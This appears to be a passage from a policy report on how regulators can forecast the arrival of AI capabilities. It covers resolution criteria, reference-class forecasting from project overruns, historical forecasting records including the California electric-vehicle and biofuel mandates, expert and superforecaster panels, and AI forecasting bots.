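| Task | Carry members of the public between addresses they choose, anywhere in Greater London |
| Conditions | No staff in the car, at any hour; staff elsewhere may advise the car but not steer or brake it |
| Pass mark | At least 10,000 trips requested in 30 days in a row, and 99% of them completed without staff coming to the car |
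| Judge | Transport for London, from trip records that companies file each month |
| Deadline | The 30 days end by 31 December 2030, and the judge publishes a finding by 31 March 2031 |
| If the test is withdrawn | The transport ministry's records count instead; failing those, three people named in advance decide from the company's logs; if they cannot, the question is void |

The 99% pass mark is a share of all requested trips, so a company can't reach it by refusing the hard ones. The arrival date is the last day of the first successful 30-day run. The test gives little information about safety, because serious crashes are too rare to estimate their rate from 10,000 trips.

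The answer to the question as written could be No only because private hire law still required a driver. Officials who care only about the capability could count unpaid volunteers as passengers and ask about paying customers in a second question. The gap between the two forecasts would estimate the delay that law and business add.

The last row covers the kind of change that caused the persuasion question to fail. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has a simpler clause. If METR replaces its test suite, the question moves to the new one, provided it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. Someone must still decide what is comparable, so the London version names people in advance to make that decision.

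Several signs give away a badly defined question:

- Two informed people with the same evidence disagree about whether the event has already happened.
- The question asks what AI "could" do and names nobody to decide.
- One company can delete or redefine the category that settles the answer.
- The source it relies on has never published the figure it needs.
- It sets no limit on attempts, cost or human help.
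- Nobody outside the developer could establish when the event first happened. The instructions for settling questions in *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes forecasting questions, rule out a verdict in that case.

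## Starting from past delays in research and development

Once officials have a written test, they can ask developers when they expect to pass it, but the answers will probably be too early. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to underestimate how long their own plans will take and how much they will cost, which is called the planning fallacy. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) attributes the error to an "inside view", in which planners think through the parts of their own project and ignore how similar projects turned out.

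*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel that set out to write a school curriculum. The members guessed that the job would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this all along, but it had not affected his own guess. The team finished eight years later.

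The expert's second answer was an "outside view". Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for getting one from data instead of from one person's memory.

### Turning a promise into a distribution

A reference class is a set of past projects similar to the new one. The forecaster collects the planned and actual duration of each, counting both from the same point, such as the decision to build. The overrun is the extra time divided by the planned duration, so a project that took seven years instead of five overran by 40%. The forecaster sorts the overruns from smallest to largest to get a distribution and applies it to the new project's planned duration. If there is good evidence that the new project is easier or harder than the others, the forecaster can adjust the result. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study for a Swiss energy foundation,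 warns that adjustments without hard evidence reintroduce optimism.

That study contains one of the more detailed sets of delays, from 200 nuclear power plants and waste stores. Suppose a company promises at the start of 2027 that its kitchen robot will pass the washing-up test in five years. If the robot is neither more nor less prone to delay than a nuclear project, the promise becomes this:

| Share of past projects that had finished | Overrun | Five promised years become |
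|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5.1 years |
| 20% | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 40% | 7.0 years |
| 80% | 104% | 10.2 years |
| 90% | 145% | 12.3 years |

The median is the start of 2034, two years after the promised date, and the 80% interval runs from early 2032 to spring 2039. Fewer than one nuclear project in ten finished on time. The procedure has moved the company's best guess towards the average of the reference class and widened the interval, the two changes that *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes.

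The predicted date changes with the reference class. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 revision of official guidance, gives delay figures for several kinds of project. The dates below apply these figures, along with the nuclear figures and those for Hong Kong's roads, to the same five-year promise.

| Past projects | Number | Median overrun | Overrun that 80% stayed within | Median for a five-year promise | 80% done by |
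|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 0% | 58% | 5.0 years | 7.9 years |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% | 5.2 years | 7.0 years |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% | 5.3 years | 8.4 years |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% | 5.6 years | 7.9 years |
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% | 6.0 years | 8.1 years |
| Roads, Hong Kong | 22 or fewer | 26% | 75% | 6.3 years | 8.8 years |
| Nuclear | 200 | 40% | 104% | 7.0 years | 10.2 years |
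| IT, UK only | 36 | 51% | 140% | 7.6 years | 12.0 years |

Half of the IT projects worldwide finished on time or early, so the median alone would not show that some ran extremely late and raised the average overrun to 28%.

The range of likely overruns also depends on how far along a project was when the estimate was made. The Hong Kong row uses the estimate from when the government first accepted a road project. Measured from that estimate, 80% of projects overran by 75% or less. That limit fell to 53% for estimates made once officials had set money aside, and to 26% for those made when the project was ready for builders to bid. In the British data, the worst overruns also shrink at later stages, but the median barely changes. A forecast for a company that has only a plan for a kitchen robot therefore needs a wider interval than a forecast for one with a prototype that already loads a dishwasher.

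Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the procedure on the costs of 18 Hong Kong road projects. For each project, they calculated an allowance from the other 17 and checked whether it would have been enough. An allowance meant to be enough 80% of the time was enough in 14 cases, or 78%. This is good calibration, but the test covered costs, not dates, and used a small sample of very similar projects. The UK review reports that the method also beat conventional cost estimates in a study of 420 buildings in Turkey. According to the review, the method outperforms others only when the past projects are similar, large and numerous enough, and fewer than 20 is too few. Few AI capabilities have 20 finished predecessors with recorded planned dates.

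A forecast made this way also depends on the quality of the promise it starts from. Britain's transport ministry used reference-class forecasting to set aside money for HS2, a high-speed railway. In May 2026 the transport secretary told Parliament that its first trains would run no earlier than 2036. Budzier (2026), whose company supplied the percentages added to HS2's starting estimate, blames the estimate itself in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?* He says immature designs and hopeful assumptions had already made it too low. Adding a percentage to such an estimate does not correct it.

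The builders in these tables wanted approval, so they had a reason to promise early dates. But if strict rules apply only to capabilities that are due soon, an AI developer might name a date that is too late in order to avoid the rules. Adding 40% to that estimate would make the forecast worse.

### Projects that have not finished

The overruns above come almost entirely from completed projects. The nuclear study used the latest estimates for three waste stores that were still under construction but at least 75% complete, which it says may make the figures too low. Leaving out unfinished projects lowers the figures more, because the projects still under way tend to be the slow ones.

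Suppose ten teams start on the same day and each promises to finish in two years. Six years later, six of them have finished, after 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 years, and four are still working. The median of the six finished teams is 3.25 years, an overrun of 63%. But the other four need more than six years. Counting all ten, the median falls between the teams that took four and five years, at 4.5 years, an overrun of 125%. It will take more than six years for 80% of the teams to finish, although no finished team took longer than five.

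This only works so neatly because the teams started together. Suppose instead that three projects finished after three, four and six years, a fourth is still going after three and a half years, and a fifth is still going after seven. The usual solution, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, is to count each project for as long as anyone has observed it:

- At three years, one of five projects finishes, so 80% are unfinished.
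- At four years, only three projects have a record that long. One finishes, which leaves two thirds of the 80%, or 53%.
- At six years, one of the remaining two finishes, which leaves half of the 53%, or 27%.

The share of projects still unfinished first falls below half at six years, so the median is six years. Using only the three finished projects would have given a median of four years.

The distribution should also include abandoned projects. In Kahneman's story, 40% of the teams never finished, so half of all teams were done only when five in six of the eventual finishers were, close to the ten-year end of the expert's range. In a young field such as household robots, nearly every project is unfinished or abandoned, so a reference class of only the successes could be badly misleading.

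### How past technology forecasts turned out

Overruns measure how far projects missed the promises of the people running them, and forecasts from outsiders have a different record. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked predictions that named a year for a technological event. A prediction counted as a success if its error was within 30% of the predicted interval, so a forecast made ten years ahead could miss by three years either way. About 38% or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, as did 14% of longer-range forecasts.

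Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Adding a standard delay corrects a developer's promise, but it would move an outsider's forecast in the wrong direction about as often as the right one. Forecasters who used quantitative methods best predicted when an event would happen, while experts best predicted whether it would happen at all.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much more encouraging result. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, some from a novel by an army intelligence officer. Up to ten senior army scientists scored each prediction from 0 (wrong) to 1 (entirely right), and the average score was 0.76.

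Kott and Perconti's result differs from Fye's 14% mostly because they asked whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that appeared in 2001 counted as a full success. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats, a choice that could only lower the score, and did not count technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted. They say that failing to predict a technology is as serious as making a false prediction. For a regulator it is probably worse, because no rule will be in preparation.

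Forecasts of AI itself have done poorly. *How we're predicting AI–or failing to* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015) examined 95 predictions of when AI would be created. The experts contradicted each other considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. These were forecasts of AI in general, so the result is weaker evidence about narrow capabilities with a written test.

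*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to check at least 400 old predictions for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted a firmer answer. Muehlhauser (2019), who worked there, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that such exercises teach little of value, partly because the old predictions are often too vague to judge. The percentages in this field are therefore rough. The gap between short and long horizons in Fye's data is large enough to take seriously, but 14% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular forecast for 2040 is right.

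### Two rules that counted on a technology

Regulators have already written rules that depended on a forecast of a technology, and at least two of those forecasts went badly wrong. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required carmakers to produce a growing share of vehicles with no emissions. The California Air Resources Board's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) gives the shares as 2% in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Carmakers therefore had eight years' notice of the first requirement and thirteen of the last. Here is how the Board revised the rule, and how many electric cars there were:

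| Year | The Board's decision | Electric vehicles in California |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Drops the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and keeps 10% for 2003 | About 1,200 registered |
| 1998 | Gives partial credit for very clean petrol cars | |
| 2000 | Keeps the 10% for 2003 | About 2,300 on the road |
| 2001 | Lets large carmakers meet all but 2 points of the 10% with hybrids and very clean petrol cars | |
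| 2003 | Restarts the quotas in 2005 and adds an option to build fuel cell cars instead | Just over 4,000 sold or leased since 1998 |

With the 1996 decision, the California Air Resources Board assured Californians in *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB* that more than 800,000 electric vehicles would be on the state's roads by 2010. By 2000, according to the board's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*, the carmakers had built the demonstration vehicles the state demanded and then stopped.

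Zero-emission vehicles eventually passed 10% of the market. Their share of new cars was 25.3% in 2024 and 22.9% in 2025, according to Veloz's *California Hits 2.5 Million New EVs Sold Milestone in Q4 2025*. The California Energy Commission (2026) put it at 19.1% for the second quarter of 2026, including plug-in hybrids.

The Board was also wrong about which technology would succeed. Under the 2003 option, carmakers could satisfy the rule by jointly building 250 fuel cell cars by 2008, with the number rising in stages to 50,000 for 2015 to 2017. In the second quarter of 2026, Californians bought 75,597 battery cars and 81 fuel cell cars. A forecaster in 2003 could have correctly predicted the year zero-emission car sales would rise sharply and still have written a rule around the wrong technology.

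The Board meant the 1990 quotas to bring the technology about, so it would be unfair to score them as a pure forecast. It credits the mandate with advances in hybrids and cleaner petrol cars. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) says the rule may also have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, a pioneering electric car, but that the technology advanced more slowly than regulators had expected in 1990. Drivers told the Board in 2000 that dealers had turned them away when they asked for electric cars, so some of the delay came from carmakers' reluctance to sell rather than from the batteries.

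The second case is cellulosic biofuel, which is made from the woody parts of plants. For 2012, Congress required the use of 500 million ethanol-equivalent gallons, but let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lower the figure if it projected a shortfall. The EPA projected 8.65 million gallons (10.45 million ethanol-equivalent), about 2% of the original requirement, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, had projected 6.9 million, according to farmdoc daily (2013), a University of Illinois publication.

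An oil industry association sued, arguing that the EPA had favoured high projections to encourage the biofuel industry. In January 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed and threw out the projection, ruling that the agency's method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy" (Justia's summary of *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA*, 2013). The court accepted that Congress wanted to drive the industry forward, but said the law required an accurate projection. Under a law like this, an agency cannot raise its forecast to encourage an industry.

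The statistics office's lower number was no better. Loy (2013), in *Court faults EPA on biofuel projection*, reported after the ruling that the fuel was still commercially "nonexistent". Neutrality would have made the EPA's forecast lawful without making it accurate. The power to revise the figure before the year began limited the damage by allowing a 98% cut to the mandate. In California, by contrast, every correction needed a new vote by the Board, and carmakers lobbied each time.

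### Choosing the class

The tables of overruns depend on which class of projects the forecaster chooses, and more data will not fix this weakness. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that this choice "involves both art and science". The kitchen robot runs on software, so a forecaster could class it with IT projects. The median is five years in the worldwide IT figures and 7.6 years in the British ones, and both samples are larger than the 20 projects that the UK review calls for.

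Large projects also run late far more often than early, while several AI capabilities have come early, such as the mathematical research that Planned Obsolescence had called unlikely in 2026. In the Swiss study, the nuclear project that finished furthest ahead of schedule was 15% early. Judging by that record, something promised in five years will take at least four years and three months, so a regulator who needs three years to write a rule could feel almost certain of being ready in time. If the robot arrived after two years, the record of past projects would have given no warning.

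Part of the conflict disappears because the AI capabilities that arrived early mostly beat forecasts by outsiders, whose errors in Fye's data go both ways. Many of these capabilities also had no project plan to overrun, since they appeared when a company trained a more capable general model. Past overruns are the right correction when a specific company promises a specific product, but forecasting a capability nobody has promised requires a reference class of past forecasts.

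Three features of a capability seem worth checking when choosing among classes. The best supported is whether it has to work in the physical world. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and communications, had an average accuracy of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protective equipment. A forecast failed if the technology did not exist by 2020, so physical technologies were late more often. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel rated 100 predictions from 1967 about the rest of the century. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, against less than half in other fields. One suggested reason is that computing already had steady trends in 1967 that forecasters could extend. However, Fye and colleagues' forecasts of autonomous and robotic technologies, which are physical, were also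 more accurate than most.

The evidence that safety certification causes delays is much weaker. Nuclear projects need elaborate approval and run late, but the 23 underground mines in the same study had a median overrun of 50%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable. Mines have safety rules too, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that approval isn't the main reason nuclear projects overrun. Certification also tends to delay a machine's sale rather than the date it first works, so it belongs mainly in forecasts of deployment.

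Easy repeated testing is the most plausible of the three features but has the least evidence behind it. A program that writes code can fail and retry thousands of times a day, while a self-driving car has to meet rare dangers on real roads. Coding agents have mostly advanced faster than forecast, and driverless cars came late. But people thought of the feature because of these cases, so the cases cannot also confirm that it matters. None of the studies above sorted its projects by how easy they were to test.

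An official who can't decide between two classes can average them. For the five-year promise, past delays on bridges and tunnels imply an 80% chance of arrival within seven years, and past delays on nuclear projects imply 50%. Weighting the two equally gives 65%. The range from 50% to 80% is worth publishing with the average, because it comes from the choice of class and adding more bridges and reactors to the tables wouldn't remove it.

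## Asking experts and forecasters

People who follow the field may know about recent laboratory results that tables of past delays don't include. A regulator can collect their judgement through expert elicitation, in which an organiser asks a group of people the same precisely worded question and combines their answers into one probability distribution over arrival dates.

It is unclear whether experts can foresee AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers, cites a long-running study in which political experts made less accurate predictions than crude statistical extrapolation. AI may be even harder to predict because it depends on breakthroughs. But progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, and experts who know the equivalent trends in AI could use them to make forecasts.

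### Turning answers into a distribution

Organisers usually recruit domain experts, such as AI researchers, or superforecasters, whose tournament forecasts, mostly about world events, have been unusually accurate. Each person gives a few points on their own probability distribution for the arrival date. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent, such as the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

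They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero today and rises to 100%, with a long tail of late dates. If someone gives 10% to arrival within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, a gamma curve can pass within one or two percentage points of all three. It also gives a chance of arrival within 10 years, which the person wasn't asked about, of a little under 25%. Because the curve always reaches 100%, it cannot represent any chance that the capability will never arrive.

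Adamczewski points out that fitting the curves and pooling them both require judgement. Averaging the dates is a poor way to pool. If one expert is sure that a capability will arrive in 2028 and another is sure of 2048, the average is 2038, a year neither expects. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a 50% chance by 2028 and 100% by 2048, which preserves the disagreement. Grace and colleagues average probabilities, while other organisers take the median answer to each question.

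The choice between mean and median matters most when estimating the chance of early arrival. If four members of a panel give a 4% chance of arrival within three years and a fifth gives 54%, the mean is 14% and the median is 4%. The mean is the better guide if the fifth member knows something the others don't, but not if that member was careless, and the organiser can find out which by asking for reasons.

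### Why the median beats most of the group

On any single question, the median answer is at least as close to the truth as half of the group's answers. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further away, and vice versa. Because individual members do well on some questions and badly on others, the median tends to be more accurate than most of them over many questions.

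Averaged probabilities have a similar advantage under the Brier score. For any yes-or-no question, the score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the spread of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean). If three people give 20%, 50% and 80% to an event that then happens, their scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The spread is 0.06, so the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

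Pooling forecasts cannot remove an error that they all share. If every forecast is far too low, the median will be more accurate than half of them but still far too low.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Forecasters made an error of this kind in one of the earliest careful tests of forecasting about AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

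One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, forecasting 57% when the result was 68%. AI did somewhat better than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat worse on a test of recognizing images altered to cause mistakes.

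The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline and raised the record from about 7%. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. When scores jump like this, a comparison on any single date depends on luck. A good forecast would have put most of its probability on small gains and some on a large jump, but the Hypermind forecast put very little on a score as high as 50.3%.

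Hypermind limited how wide some distributions could be, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which used software without that limit. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

By June 2023 the record on the MATH benchmark was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked that year's forecasts from the website Metaculus level with his own, followed by those of AI experts in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters in the same tournament, and then Hypermind. The ranking rests on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts along with the others. The tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so he had to compare its participants' forecasts with newer forecasts instead of results. His explanation for the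 experts' good showing still seems plausible. A year earlier he had thought AI researchers were worse than the forecasters, but he had based that on hallway conversations. He thinks they did better in the tournament because they were asked for numbers and offered a small reward for accuracy.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute convened 169 domain experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and four of those were about how well AI systems would do on tests.

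| What happened | Average probability from superforecasters | From domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Top score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. General improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so a forecaster who underestimated that one trend would have missed on every row.

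Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The AI rows alone therefore don't show that experts forecast technology better. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

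As theory predicts, pooling improved accuracy, and the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. However, individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, an official who pays for a panel should check that it improves on trend extrapolation.

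### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers include many more people, but each puts in less effort. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and covered 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events six years later, after the launch of ChatGPT, and found that overall the researchers had neither hyped nor underestimated progress.

Their expectations changed between surveys, though. Researchers gave later dates in 2023 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved the dates for 21 of 32 tasks earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. The answers also depend on who responds. In all three surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

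By far the largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered another round of the survey. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Each of the seven carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 AI appears to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

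The median date was therefore about 28 years too late, even though the forecast was less than two years old. The researchers may have given some chance to arrival by 2026, which the median alone doesn't show. But a regulator who had planned around the median would have had no rule in preparation. Todd, who mostly forecast earlier dates than other people did, gave only a 7% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

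The older survey's good record was on narrower tasks over about six years, so it gives little reason to trust the researchers' dates for harder capabilities decades away.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has conducted monthly surveys about AI with a standing panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people repeatedly answer questions with written resolution criteria, the panel should in time produce the track record that one-off surveys lack.

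*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. If variation here means variance, a regulator who consults one typical expert would have to widen that expert's interval by about 40% to represent the whole panel, because the panel's variance is twice the expert's and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Experts disagreed widely about mathematics. The top quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30% or less.

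The panel's headline dates also need careful reading. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a system that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% of cases in which it doesn't happen this century. Including them gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which arrival is as likely as not falls around 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

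The panel's early forecasts have underestimated AI capabilities. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, would reach 23% by the end of 2026. His prediction was well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public, but the top score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. In the spring 2026 survey, panelists forecast how long a software task AI could handle by the end of the year, and AI nearly reached their median forecast before the survey closed.

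Todd's October 2026 review covers 18 months of forecasts from several sources. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered extreme, was one of the more accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted, although it underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 when the real figure was about $65 billion.

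Todd chose which forecasts to review, and any such ranking favours those who predicted the fastest progress when progress is accelerating. Had AI stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would now be at the top, as they were on carbon capture. The finding that forecasters underestimated AI progress is better established than the ranking. It matches the 2021 contest, the persuasion tournament, and an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website, which found that forecasters competing for money on Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate. Most people expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and by Todd's account they were right.

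### Company leaders

Todd found that only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger that logs the most prominent public predictions about AI, reports much worse results. By September 2026, only one of the five predictions it had settled had come true. The misses included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

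The two scores conflict less than they seem to. The ledger marks a prediction as missed if the deadline passes, so something that arrives nine months late counts the same as something that never arrives, whereas Todd measures how late it was. The ledger also has only five settled cases, chosen from the most prominent claims, which are unlikely to be typical. Todd's measure is more useful to a regulator with a three-year lead time, who needs to know how late predictions run, but his review is too informal to supply a standard correction.

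Leaders of AI companies have an incentive to name early dates, which help them raise money, hire staff and sell products. They also have better information than outsiders. One participant in both Hypermind and the persuasion tournament, replying to Steinhardt, wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did.

Companies' incentive to name early dates could reverse under rules that are strict only for capabilities expected soon. It therefore seems best to ask companies for facts, such as internal test scores and training run dates, require them by law to answer truthfully, and let outsiders make the forecast. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make predictions about.

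### Intervals that are too narrow

Underestimating progress would do less harm if forecasters gave wide intervals, but in the 2021 contest the actual scores on both MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of their distributions. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH a year later, though the MMLU score again fell far outside their predicted range.

Steinhardt's second review compares two forecasts of the top MATH score in 2024 that had nearly the same median. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, while Steinhardt had 80.7% and 97.5%. In 2023 the Metaculus crowd, with a year of extra evidence, gave a 15% chance that the score would pass the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would pass his. For a well-calibrated forecast, that chance would be 5%. He attributes the difference mainly to his practice at calibration, since most novices make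 such intervals too narrow.

A forecasting platform can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on AI questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the pooled probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas the platforms systematically overestimated or underestimated what would happen. A regulator therefore needs to see a platform's record on AI questions.

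### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make these forecasts, and on general questions they roughly match the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

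In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. The best AI systems on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with questions drawn from public statistics and prediction markets, were statistically level with superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

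Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions used to test AI forecasters need only a sports database or climate records. It adds that nobody has checked whether the leading AI systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. Both points bear on arrival dates, which can't be looked up in a database and often have no market. Even so, people's 2025 lead over AI has largely gone. De Neufville, a forecaster who had judged AI uncompetitive a year earlier, puts it close to top human performance in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he works with a company that builds forecasting bots.

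Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of date predictions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, published between January 2024 and March 2026, into questions for six AI models. GPT-5.4's predictions of the month in which an advance would appear were on average 9.5 months too late, and only 15% were within three months of the actual date. For one finding about opioid drugs, it predicted November 2029, but the paper came out in December 2025. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, no model got more than 53% right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

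The lateness is partly an effect of the design. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, and the scored advances all appeared in the next seven months. It could therefore guess only a few months too early but years too late. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look late if scored only on things that had already happened. The yes-or-no result doesn't have this flaw and is more worrying. The models in the study are also older than today's best, and the questions concern science in general, so the study is weak evidence about how a current system would predict when an AI capability will arrive.

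### Choices for a regulator

A regulator's panel should include both domain experts and superforecasters, because experts have expected more progress than superforecasters and each group has been more accurate in a different field. The organiser can give everyone the simple trend line at the start and require a reason for departing from it, since individual participants in the tournament did not outperform it. AI systems are cheap to add. It would be sensible to use several from different developers and score them separately, since a company's model might reflect the company's view of its products.

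Panel members should answer alone first, then read each other's reasons and revise. The regulator should publish the mean, the median and the spread. Adding members doesn't make up for weak forecasting records. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the ten best trailed by 0.26. A regulator can similarly test candidates first, with a set of AI questions that resolve within a year, and select the best.

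The same questions can be used to estimate how much to widen the interval. Suppose that, at the start of 2027, a panel expects a capability by the end of 2034, with an 80% interval from the end of 2031 to the end of 2042. The panel has also answered 30 short questions with 80% intervals. About 24 of those intervals should have contained the right answer, but only 18 did, and in nearly all the misses progress was faster than the interval allowed. If the fast side of every interval had been 1.6 times as long, 24 would have contained the answer. Stretching the fast side of the capability's interval by the same factor lengthens it from three years to nearly five, so the date by which the capability has a 10% chance of arriving moves from the end of 2031 to early 2030. If a rule begun at the start of 2027 takes three years, the chance that the capability arrives first rises from well under 10%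 to nearly 10%.

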